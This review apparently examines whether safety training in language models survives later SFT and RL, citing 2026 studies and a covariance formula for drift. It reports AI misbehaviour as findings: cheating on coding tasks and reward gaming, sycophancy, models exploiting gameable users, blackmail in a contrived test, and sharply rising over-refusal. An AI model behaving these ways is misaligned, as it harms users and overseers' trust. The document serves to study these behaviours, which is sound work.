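Experiments with small open models show that the balance of the data matters as well as the amount. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1 billion parameters that was trained for safety in a dedicated SFT stage, after preference tuning had given negative results. Its developers expanded the harmful prompts from 50 to 465, which produced 1,539 example refusals, but left the amount of general data unchanged, so its share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly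 doubled, and restoring the proportion of general data fixed most of the problem. The model still refused some requests for help with a friend in crisis until the developers added examples of helping in such situations. These intermediate tests used only 16 safety prompts and 34 over-refusal prompts, so the sizes of the changes are rough.

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tested mixtures of 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 safety examples with between 600 and 1,400 examples meant to reduce over-refusal, keeping the starting model and training settings fixed. The researchers settled on 1,200 of each. Reflection AI uses a very different ratio, one harmless prompt for every five harmful ones, but it uses its prompts in RL, where a prompt that the model already handles well has little effect.

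An unbalanced set of safety data can greatly change a model's behavior on topics the set doesn't cover. *Safety for Whom?* trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to refuse harmful political requests. After four epochs, its rate of unsafe answers on other harmful topics fell from 26% to 0.1%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

The content of the safe answers can matter more than their number. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared example answers that only refuse, that only explain why the request is a problem, and that do both. Models trained on explanations alone refused fewer harmless requests, and this held when the researchers enlarged the safety set from 256 examples to 2,048.

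Adding safety data can even make a model less safe. *DataRx* (2026) tested different proportions of safety data in fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, starting from three open chat models that had already had safety training. Safer models generally refused more harmless prompts. Larger proportions of safety examples from BeaverTails, a public collection, made the models less safe, and the researchers suspect that low-quality or noisy examples were the cause. The attack success rate rose with the share of safety data in some other cases too, possibly because the models learned the particular risks in a narrow selection of examples but little about the broader safety boundary. Knowing the percentage of safety data is therefore of little use without also knowing what the examples are.

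### Replacing 5% of an RL mixture

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested the RL stage at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. The baseline used OpenAI's standard RL mixture throughout. For the other, they replaced 5% of that mixture with conversations in which the model was rewarded for what they call beneficial traits.

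A language model wrote each conversation from descriptions of a trait and a domain. There were 15 traits, including truthfulness, corrigibility (staying open to correction or shutdown) and planning for things that could go wrong, and 12 domains, including health, law, education and engineering. A conversation on the planning trait might concern how to stop a medication safely or roll out a risky firmware update in stages. Each conversation had its own grading criteria, and the researchers steered the model toward situations that a blanket refusal would handle badly. The data covers much more than refusals and comes close to the wider dispositions that most safety tests leave out.

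On held-out conversations of the same kind, which tested seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 on average, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. A second test used 53 evaluations built independently of the training data, covering deception, cheating on tasks, scheming, safety and health. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

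| Measure at the end of training | Baseline | With 5% trait data |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Refusals on alignment evaluations | 13.2% | 23.9% |
| Refusals in everyday conversations | 1.5% | 2.7% |

Giving up 5% of the standard data did not lower the capability scores. The gains in mathematics and instruction following are within the range of chance, but the 7-point gain in software engineering is outside it, by the researchers' test. It is surprising that conversations about honesty and caution would improve coding this much. The error bars cover variation between test samples but not between training runs, so ordinary differences between two runs could explain part of this gain, and perhaps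 part of the alignment gains.

Two further runs tested whether the alignment gains came only from overlap between training topics and test topics. In one, the researchers left all health and science conversations out of the 5%, and the model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations. In the other, they used only health conversations and tested on other subjects. The health-only model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, by 11.3 points on average, with 14 significant improvements and one significant decline. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. It gained 3.7 points on a general misalignment test, which could be chance.

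The transfer from health to other subjects initially surprised the researchers, but it fits their finding that scores on alignment tests are weakly correlated. They compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations and found an average rank correlation of 0.107, which is more than chance would produce. One underlying factor accounted for 28% of the variance. Honesty, rule-following and resistance to cheating therefore rise and fall together to some extent, but the correlation is low enough that one could easily fall while another holds.

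In another control, the researchers used the same 5% of conversations but graded them for general helpfulness and instruction following. The resulting model did not improve significantly over the baseline on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. The benefit therefore came from the grading criteria, and the prompts alone contributed little. For removal experiments, this means that deleting the safety reward could weaken safe behavior as much as deleting the whole safety set.

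Refusals explain part of the gain. The trait-trained model refused nearly twice as often on the alignment evaluations, and on a test about users' emotional reliance on the model, its refusals rose from 7% to 40%. When the researchers compared only prompts that both models had answered, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average. But seven of the 20 tested the trained traits themselves, and the average gain on the other 13 was about 0.06. On tests of scheming and of deception in the model's written reasoning, the gain was close to zero.

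Evaluation awareness might also inflate the results. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use anonymized prompts from real users, which look less like tests. The trait-trained model won 14 of these, but its average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 overall. Either the real prompts leave less room for improvement or some of the larger gain appears only on artificial tests.

### What OpenAI's baseline leaves open

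The comparison shows that a 5% share of well-chosen RL data makes a difference by the end of training. To tell whether the behavior decays without that data, we also need the starting model's score. Suppose the trait-trained model ends at 69 and the baseline at 60. If both started at 60, the trait data taught something new and the standard mixture did no harm. If both started at 69, the standard mixture lowered the score by 9 points and the trait data prevented that loss. The headline figures all compare final models, so they can't distinguish between these two cases.

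The contents of the standard mixture also matter, and Jagadeesh and colleagues do not describe them. They say that it contained none of the new trait scenarios, but not whether it contained other safety data, such as refusal training. Two details hint that it was not a pure capability mixture. They describe the conversations in the health-only run as similar to typical health RL data apart from the reward, and they add in a blog post about the work that OpenAI uses health data across its training stages. If the baseline did include safety training, the experiment measures the value of adding more data to an existing program, and we could learn little from it about what happens when a developer removes safety data altogether.

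The researchers also tested how well the new behavior held up when they put harmful instructions before the conversations, such as a persona that gives misleading medical guidance. On five health and mental-health evaluations, the baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A helpful medical persona raised both scores by about the same amount, so the trait-trained model had not become generally unresponsive to instructions.

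In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. A model that had received trait RL lost 0.08 on a general misalignment evaluation and 0.07 on a set of alignment questions, while a model that had received no RL lost 0.36 and 0.46. The two were closer on medical evaluations. Their scores on HealthBench, a test that physicians helped to write, fell by 0.31 and 0.35 respectively. These results can't show that trait RL in particular made the model's values durable, because the comparison model had not gone through standard RL. As Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, the protection might come from a large amount of RL of any kind. Resisting training toward bad advice is also probably harder than surviving training on unrelated tasks, but the mechanisms could differ, and a model might do well on one and badly on the other.

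### Gemini with and without the later stages

In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT on the Gemini mixture, then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through RL. The tests covered over-refusal, unsafe answers, choices in invented ethical dilemmas, and cheating on a coding task in which the model had to make a program run faster while a fixed script timed it. Automated graders also looked for unwanted behavior in answers to 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's developer tool.

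The team found the scores "remarkably similar" across the tests and concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT combined. The result surprised them, and they warn against applying it to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

The result rules out a large net loss of safe behavior during Gemini's later training on the behaviors tested. It fits the self-sustaining hypothesis, in which SFT sets the level of safe behavior and RL leaves it unchanged. It fits the other hypotheses equally well if the RL mixture contained safety data, because a small share of safety prompts could have restored whatever training on the other tasks eroded. A third possibility is that RL included safety training that had little effect, and one reader of the post suggested that Google's safety RL may be weak. These explanations all predict the same scores,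 and only a run with the safety data removed from the RL mixture would tell them apart. Google DeepMind's post does not describe that mixture.

The similar cheating scores are harder to reconcile with the idea that RL rewards push good behavior out. The production models cheated about as often as the models trained only with SFT, even though one would expect a model to learn shortcuts on automatically scored coding tasks. One explanation is that the models had already learned to cheat from the SFT data. Another reader asked whether "SFT" in the post includes training on another model's outputs. If an earlier Gemini that had been through RL wrote some of the example answers, the SFT-only models would have picked up effects of RL from them, and the comparison would understate what RL does.

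The team's next post, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, gives some support to this reading. It examines three traits that SFT-only Gemini has and other models lack, which it calls hereditary: expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The team found that deleting the SFT examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly as a way to remove it. If bad traits can survive this filtering, good ones may too. Deleting every example labeled as safety data from an SFT set could then leave much of the safe behavior in place, and an experimenter who saw little change would be wrong to conclude that the model needed no safety data.

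Later training changed little in Google's Gemini results, while 5% of the RL mixture changed a great deal in OpenAI's. These results are compatible if the effect of the RL stage depends on what it rewards. OpenAI's gains appeared only when the rewards targeted the behavior directly. When the trait conversations were rewarded for generic helpfulness, the model did no better than with the standard mixture alone. Google's production mixture may have had a similarly small effect on these behaviors.

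## How training on a reward that ignores safety can change safety

RL can change how often a model behaves safely even when the reward ignores safety. This happens when the model's safe answers tend to score higher or lower than its unsafe ones. For a single prompt, a short formula gives the direction and size of the change. The formula is exact only for an idealized model, and real networks differ from that model in ways that matter for refusals.

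### Reweighting answers under a KL penalty

Unrestrained RL pushes a model toward whatever scores best. Many recipes therefore subtract a KL penalty from the reward, which makes it costly to move away from a reference model, usually the one that the run started from. Take one prompt. Let p(y) be the reference model's probability of writing the answer y, q(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training then maximizes

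(average reward under q) − β · KL(q‖p),

where KL(q‖p) is the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) over the trained model's answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible q is

q*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, write r(y) as β · ln(exp(r(y)/β)). The objective then simplifies to β · ln Z − β · KL(q‖q*). The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is a cost that disappears only when q equals q*.

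Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, training multiplies the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's by about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and a larger shift.

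### The change in the safety rate

Give each answer a safety value s, which is 1 if the answer is safe and 0 if it isn't, and write w for the answer's weight. Before training, the safety rate is E[s], the average of s over the reference model's answers. After training, each answer counts in proportion to its weight, so the rate becomes E[s·w] / E[w]. The covariance of s and w is E[s·w] − E[s]·E[w] by definition, and substituting it gives

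safety rate after − safety rate before = Cov(s, w) / E[w].

Safety rises if safe answers tend to carry larger weights, and falls if unsafe answers do. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, by researchers at Amazon Web Services and Duke University, derives this result for RLVR. The paper presents it as a limit on how far safety can drift, but the proof gives the exact size and direction of the change. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved the same equality for any measurable feature of an answer in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In their experiments on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, the reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall.

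Suppose a model has two ways, or routes, of handling a task. It takes a safe route 80% of the time and succeeds on half of those attempts. It takes an unsafe route 20% of the time and succeeds on 70%. The reward counts only success, so treat each route's success rate as its reward. With β = 1, the weights are exp(0.5) ≈ 1.649 and exp(0.7) ≈ 2.014, and

E[w] = 0.8 × 1.649 + 0.2 × 2.014 ≈ 1.722

Cov(s, w) = 0.8 × 1.649 − 0.8 × 1.722 ≈ −0.058

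change = −0.058 / 1.722 ≈ −0.034.

The safe share falls from 0.80 to about 0.77. With β = 0.1, the weights are about 148 and 1,097, and the safe share falls to about 0.35. If the two routes succeed equally often, their weights are equal, the covariance is zero, and the safe share stays at 0.80 for any β.

The size of the drop also depends on how often the model takes the safe route before training. With the same success rates and β = 0.1, a model that starts at 99% drops only to about 93%. Shapira and colleagues show that the change is proportional to P(1−P), where P is the starting share of the behavior. The same factor appears in Reflection AI's formula.

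### Prompts that the training never includes

The formula applies to each prompt separately, so, like Reflection AI's formula, it predicts that a mathematics reward changes nothing on harmful requests, which never come up in training. It also predicts almost no change on the mathematics problems themselves, since almost any solution to an algebra problem is safe and s hardly varies.

Neither formula can rule out fading, because both leave out the side effects of updating parameters that all prompts share. Training on one task can also change behavior on others. Reflection AI trained its alignment teacher partly on tool-use tasks, some of which required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information. Afterward, the model asked unnecessary follow-up questions in ordinary conversations too. Reflection AI corrected this by adding graders that penalized such questions in those conversations.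 The tool-use tasks may not be the only cause, because Reflection AI also describes follow-up questions as a common way to game its helpfulness reward, which may have encouraged them directly.

For prompts in the training mixture, reward advantages predict change fairly well. Reflection AI fitted the learning constant in its population-genetics formula on a single run, then predicted how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on the best of several attempts by the starting model. The same approach correctly predicted whether certain misbehaviors would grow or shrink under different rewards. But the misbehaviors that Reflection AI names, such as unnecessary formatting, are matters of style, and these results are little evidence about refusals of prompts outside the training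 mixture.

### Independence of success and safety

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* guarantees unchanged safety only if success and safety are statistically independent across routes, meaning that knowing whether a route is safe gives no information about whether it succeeds. This is easy to accept for algebra but much harder for a coding agent that could finish sooner by disabling a failing test or using a password it was told to leave alone. According to the paper, well-designed rewards should produce independence, but its experiments test whether safety changed, not whether success and safety were independent.

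When independence fails, the paper offers a weaker guarantee that the change can't exceed the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of how far the trained probabilities have moved. In the example with β = 1, this limit is 0.085, and the actual fall is 0.034. With β = 0.1, the limit is 1.12, which is uninformative because a rate can't change by more than 1.

Equal average scores may not keep the safe share stable either. Suppose safe answers always score 0.5, while unsafe answers score 0 or 1 equally often. With β = 0.1, the unsafe answers that score 1 get very large weights, and the safe share falls from 0.80 to about 0.05. Shapira and colleagues warn that rare, very high-scoring answers can reverse the direction of drift in this way. A reward of only 0 or 1 avoids the problem, because two kinds of answer with the same success rate then have the same average weight. The problem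 remains with graded rewards from a judge or reward model.

### What happens inside a route

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* also assumes that each route has a fixed rate of success and safety, so training can change how often the model takes a route but not how well it does on that route. The worked example used this assumption when it treated 0.5 and 0.7 as rewards. In reality, RL rewards individual answers, and a model can learn to make fewer mistakes on the safe route.

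Shapira and colleagues' identity holds without the assumption, so we can rework the example with weights on individual answers. Each correct answer has weight exp(1/β) and each wrong answer has weight 1. When β is small, wrong answers become very rare, and the safe share approaches the share of correct answers that were initially safe, 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.14) ≈ 0.74.

| Penalty | Safe share if training changes only the choice of route | Safe share if training can favor individual correct answers |
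|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| β = 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| None, very long run | Falls toward 0 | Rises toward 1 |

The last row applies a result from *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes GRPO without a KL penalty. Like Reflection AI, the paper treats GRPO as a form of natural selection among kinds of answer. If the two kinds are the safe and unsafe routes, the safe route eventually disappears because it succeeds 20 points less often, and a smaller difference would only make this take longer. If the kinds are instead correct safe answers, correct unsafe answers and wrong answers, GRPO eliminates the wrong answers and ends up favoring whichever correct kind was more common at the start, here the safe one (0.40 against 0.14).

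Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted grading. Accuracy improved as long as the grader passed correct programs more often than wrong ones, and fell once the grader passed wrong programs more often. They did not study safety.

Real training probably lies between the two columns, so the fall to 0.35 is a pessimistic figure. The comparison suggests that whether safe behavior lasts through a long run depends on whether the model can learn to succeed while staying safe. If it can, the unsafe route loses its advantage as the model's skill improves. But if some tasks can only be finished by breaking a rule, safe behavior can only succeed so often, and training on the reward replaces it with unsafe behavior.

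### RLVR and SFT on Qwen2.5

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* then tests the theory on the open Qwen2.5 family. The team compared six models trained with RLVR and two trained with SFT to the models each started from. The team trained three of the RLVR models and took the rest from other groups. Five prompt sets covered hate speech (178 prompts), controversial topics (40), physical dangers (100), harmful questions (100) and a broad selection from BeaverTails (1,000). One classifier marked each answer as harmful or not, and another scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4.

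Averaged over models and prompts, RLVR lowered the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 4.1) and barely changed the harmfulness score (−0.02). SFT raised the share by 24.8 points and the score by 0.83. The team concludes that RLVR preserves safety guardrails. The individual results for the BeaverTails prompts are less uniform.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
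|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | RLVR on mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
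| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The improvement in the average comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that answered most of the harmful prompts before RL began and so had little safe behavior to lose. Only the instruction-tuned models, marked "Instruct", can show decay. All three RLVR runs that started from them ended with more harmful answers on BeaverTails. Two of the increases are small enough to be due to chance. The third, in the 32-billion-parameter model, is 5.8 points, or nearly four standard errors, and raised the rate of harmful answers by more than 50%. That model's rate stayed roughly level on the four smaller prompt sets. The team included REINFORCE++, another RL algorithm, to check that the result didn't depend on GRPO.

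RLVR still did far less damage than SFT from the same starting point, but it also improved the model's mathematics much less. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, SFT raised the 32-billion-parameter model from 81.6% to 93.2% and 91.6%, while RLVR raised it only to 82.2%. Training that has so little effect on a model's mathematics may well have little effect on its refusals too. RLVR greatly improved the mathematics of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but neither had been through instruction tuning. The experiments therefore don't show what happens to a model with good refusals when RLVR greatly improves its reasoning.

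These results also provide little support for the theory. The team set β to 0.0001 for its 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the larger one. At β = 0.001, if one route succeeds one percentage point more often than another, the theoretical optimum multiplies its relative odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. The KL penalty would hardly restrain the model at that point. The team also stopped training early, and the models were probably far from that optimum. Early stopping or the small size of the change could explain the mild results as easily as the KL penalty. The amount of training is hard to judge because the paper's main text lists the training data as GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, while its appendix lists MATH, which is harder.

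The paper describes the effects of algorithm, model size and task as slight. That description fits the average harmfulness scores better than it fits the table above. None of the five prompt sets tests for over-refusal.

### Why training on a model's own answers may protect safety

The paper attributes the contrast between RLVR and SFT to verifiable rewards. The covariance formula gives little support for this, since it holds for any reward, whether a program or a person supplies it. The methods also differ in who writes the answers. SFT usually trains a model on text from elsewhere, and even harmless text of this kind can weaken refusals. GRPO-style RL is on-policy, so the model learns only from answers it has just written.

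On-policy training can't reinforce a behavior that never appears. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, a kind of answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. They see this as a weakness of RLVR, because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from. But for the same reason, a model that never gives dangerous advice would never be rewarded for it.

No real model has exactly zero probability of giving a harmful answer, so the protection only makes it unlikely that training will reward one. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and writes five answers to each prompt, only about one prompt in 200 produces any harmful answer for the grader to reward. On the other 199, training can only choose among safe answers. SFT lacks this protection because its example answers can contain anything.

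This explanation also fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that SFT on a model's own answers reduces its safety only slightly. But the filter works only on prompts that appear in training. To cover harmful requests outside the training mixture, the explanation must assume that training on a model's own answers requires smaller changes to its parameters than training on someone else's text. This is plausible, but neither RL analysis proves it.

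### The same RL on base and safety-trained models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested the idea under a reward that encourages misbehavior. They used GRPO to train 11 open chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three simulated settings. In Therapy Talk, the model is a life coach for people with ongoing problems such as substance abuse. In Action Advice, it is a general chatbot whose users ask about something harmful they haven't tried before. In Political QA, users ask for its political opinions.

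A second language model played the user and scored each answer by how satisfied that user would be. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they wanted encouragement for a bad idea or agreement with their politics. The rest gave feedback closer to what a sensible person would want. In one Action Advice example, a trained Llama model encouraged an aspiring fashion model to take up smoking to stay thin, but steered a cautious new parent toward other ways of handling stress. A separate judge rated how harmful the answers were, and the researchers recorded the largest gap between the two groups during training.

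Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether earlier safety training protects a model by repeating the Therapy Talk training with the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, which had no chat or safety tuning. Both base models became highly exploitative, about as much as the smallest chat models, while the 7B chat models showed little or no harmful exploitation under the same reward. The researchers conclude that the protection comes from safety training, not size. However, the comparison covers only two base models and one setting, and chat models also differ from base models in their ability to follow instructions, which could account for part of the gap.

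Across the 11 chat models, larger models exploited gameable users less in Therapy Talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in Action Advice (+0.81) and Political QA (+0.72). The researchers changed Action Advice step by step until it resembled Therapy Talk. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and greater exploitation. The link nearly reversed only once the prompts also described the user's vulnerability and both groups of users wrote in the same style. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at detecting from a user's tone that flattery will be rewarded.

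The covariance formula helps explain the differences between settings. In Political QA, the harmfulness of an answer to a gameable user accounted for 65% of the variation in its reward. It accounted for 29% in Action Advice and only 5% in Therapy Talk, where a model could also please the user by asking questions. The researchers point out that these figures come from answers the models wrote during training, so they don't measure the judge's preferences in general, but the formula uses covariance over a model's own answers. Where harm and reward were nearly unrelated, the reward put less pressure on the model to give harmful answers, so safety training had less to counteract.

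This was a harder test than leaving safety data out because the reward often directly favored harmful advice, and a loss of safety under such a reward is not decay. The runs were also short, at 600 prompts each, and updated only a small set of added parameters. The researchers trained only with GRPO, so their claim that off-policy training (training on answers from other sources) bypasses the protection rests on comparison with earlier work.

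Tests before training did not reveal which models were well protected. Qwen1.5 chat models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began Therapy Talk with no measurable exploitation. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed there for the first half of the run, then rose sharply and finished above the two smallest models. Reflection AI's formula predicts this slow start for a rare behavior with a reward advantage. Across all 11 models, size had a statistically significant correlation with exploitation during RL but not before it. Two models with the same refusal rate before a run without safety data can therefore differ greatly in how well they resist becoming unsafe during it.

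## What happens when safety training stops and other training continues

A clean test of decay first teaches a model to behave safely, then continues training it with no safety objective. Few experiments do this, and those that come close reach different results. Much of the difference seems to depend on what the later training rewards.

### Safety first, helpfulness second

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studies models that use tools, for instance to edit a patient's record or delete files. The benchmark, ToolEmu, has 144 tasks, most of them legitimate requests with a hidden risk. In one, a user asks to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin but doesn't give the new dose. In another, a user wants to free as much disk space as possible, and the model has to infer that it must not delete important files. Refusing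 is rarely the right answer, and it may be the most dangerous response when a user reports a fire and asks for a crew.

One language model acts as the agent, a second simulates the tools and their responses, and a third scores the transcript from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. ToolEmu's original helpfulness instructions in effect had the scorer judge whether the agent had finished the task safely. Plaut deleted every reference to safety from them so that the helpfulness stage would not continue to train safety.

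Plaut started with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral NeMo and Phi 4). Their developers had already given them safety training, but they scored badly from the start. Plaut had expected them to start out safe and become less so. All 19 open models Plaut tried usually acted at the first opportunity rather than gathering information. On the metformin task, the Qwen model found an order for 1,000 mg twice a day and raised it to 1,500 mg on a guess. Because these models had little safe behavior to lose, Plaut had to teach it to them first.

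Plaut trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference tuning that learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. To build the pairs, Plaut ran 27 models on every task, which gave 3,888 transcripts, and had two judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, score each one. The safety stage used pairs of transcripts from the same task whose safety scores differed by at least 2 points, and the helpfulness stage used pairs whose helpfulness scores differed by at least 2 points. Each stage made one pass through its pairs and updated only a small set of added parameters. A penalty kept the model close to the version that had entered the stage, so during helpfulness training it did not pull the safety-trained models back toward their unsafe originals.

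In each run, Plaut trained on 72 tasks and tested on the other 72, and he repeated everything with three random seeds. Each judge scored only the models trained on the other judge's ratings, so a model could not score well just by learning its own judge's quirks. After the safety stage, the Qwen model asked for the new dose when given the metformin request.

### The retention formula

Plaut compares three versions of each model:

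retention = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after the safety stage − safety after helpfulness only).

Retention is the fraction of the safety gap between a safety-only model and a helpfulness-only model that remains when helpfulness training follows safety training. A retention of 1 means the helpfulness training did not reduce safety, and 0 means the model ended up no safer than one that never had safety training.

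Suppose a model scores 2.4 after the safety stage and 2.2 after both stages, while a copy trained only on helpfulness scores 1.0. Retention is then (2.2 − 1.0) / (2.4 − 1.0) = 1.2 / 1.4 ≈ 0.86, so the model has kept 86% of its gain from safety training.

Plaut could have used the original model as the baseline instead of the helpfulness-only model, but the original model's score reflects its developers' choices rather than the effects of the two stages. Using it would raise the result by only about two points in this experiment. High retention doesn't mean that a model is safe, because a model that improved from 1.0 to 1.2 and stayed there would have a retention of 100%.

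In the real experiment, retention averaged 84% with both the usual penalty and a weaker one that allowed more change. The 95% interval was 76% to 94% for the usual penalty and 79% to 90% for the weaker one. Individual models ranged from 64% to 105%; a figure above 100% means that safety rose slightly during helpfulness training, probably by chance. Retention was 80% and 92% in versions with more trainable parameters. The table shows scores for the weaker penalty, averaged over the four models and both judges.

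| Training | Safety (0–3) | Helpfulness (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

As models became safer, they became less helpful. Across all the trained models, changes in one measure accounted for 77% of the variation in changes in the other. Training for both at once gave a result on the same trend line. The tasks don't require this trade-off, since GPT-5.1, whose transcripts were among the training examples, scored about 2.5 on both measures under one judge. In the training transcripts as a whole, safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated. Plaut leaves open whether the cause is DPO, too little data or a real conflict between the two goals.

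### How much the 84% can support

The helpfulness stage did little to improve helpfulness. Models trained only on helpfulness scored 2.21, no better than the originals. Models trained on safety first had lost 0.73 points of helpfulness, and the helpfulness stage recovered about 0.14 of them. About 82% of that loss remained, as did 84% of the safety gain. Since the stage reversed so little of the helpfulness loss, it's not surprising that it also reversed little of the safety gain. Plaut acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective, but doubts it. One reason to agree is that the safety stage used the same settings and changed the models a great deal.

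The rule for forming pairs may also have protected cautious behavior. According to Plaut, an agent that notices missing information and offers the user clear options typically scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, while one that finishes the task recklessly scores 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. The two transcripts in a pair must differ by at least 2 points, so one that scored 2 for helpfulness could never be the rejected one in a helpfulness pair. Training on these pairs could therefore discourage refusals and failed attempts, but not this useful kind of caution. Under GRPO, a score of 2 would count against the cautious answer whenever the other answers in its group scored 3.

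Estimated retention at the weaker penalty also differs by judge, at about 100% from Qwen 3 32B's scores and about 72% from GPT-5 mini's. The two judges scored differently trained models, so the gap could come from the scoring or from the training data.

Training on fixed pairs with DPO could weaken safe behavior more or less than RL would. A model trained with RL can find a shortcut that scores well and then repeat it, while DPO only shows it transcripts that others wrote. But those transcripts can include reckless successes that a safety-trained model would hardly ever produce itself. On-policy RL would seldom reinforce such behavior, because it learns only from the model's own answers.

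The safe behavior in this experiment was also new and narrow. Plaut taught and tested it on the same benchmark, and it was mostly asking before acting. Its persistence is weak evidence about the refusals that developers train into chat models, which even harmless fine-tuning can weaken. Plaut does not see the result as contradicting research showing this, because the setting is different, and suggests that careful agents may already be close to the best strategy for helpfulness, so helpfulness training would change them little.

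### A clinical assistant that learned to ask less

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, used RL for the second stage, and more of the safe behavior disappeared. They trained MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, on simulated patients. In one task, the model handles a request to refill a prescription. It can ask about 12 findings, such as declining kidney function, before it approves, changes, denies or escalates the request. The model doesn't see the patient's true risk. The reward is the value of the final decision for that patient minus 0.03 for each question.

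The researchers began with a supervised warmup on 800 example dialogues that showed suitable questions and decisions. They then ran 60 steps of GRPO on a pool of 300 simulated cases and tested the model on 60 others.

| Refill model | Average reward | Reward on high-risk patients | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| After the supervised warmup | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
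| After RL | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |

RL gave the best average reward but the worst result on high-risk patients. Only 7 of the 60 test patients were high-risk, so the 0.163 drop in their reward lowered the average by about 0.02, while the other 53 gained about 0.15 each. Asking 1.5 fewer questions accounted for 0.045 of the total gain of 0.113, and the rest came from decisions that scored better on ordinary patients. According to Murphy and Saenz, the warmup had taught the model to investigate harmless cases too much.

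The model cannot be brief with ordinary patients and thorough with high-risk ones without first asking questions to tell them apart. Asking fewer questions of everyone can therefore raise the average reward even though it harms a few patients. On these figures, it would raise the average reward unless nearly half the patients were high-risk.

### Decay or selection for brevity

The fall in questions was a loss of safe behavior, but the behavior probably did not fade from lack of practice. The reward penalized every question, so shorter dialogues scored higher whenever the decision was the same, and RL favors whatever tends to go with a higher reward. Of the three hypotheses, this looks like pushing-out. It still counts as decay, because the reward favored brevity in general and even penalized bad decisions on high-risk patients.

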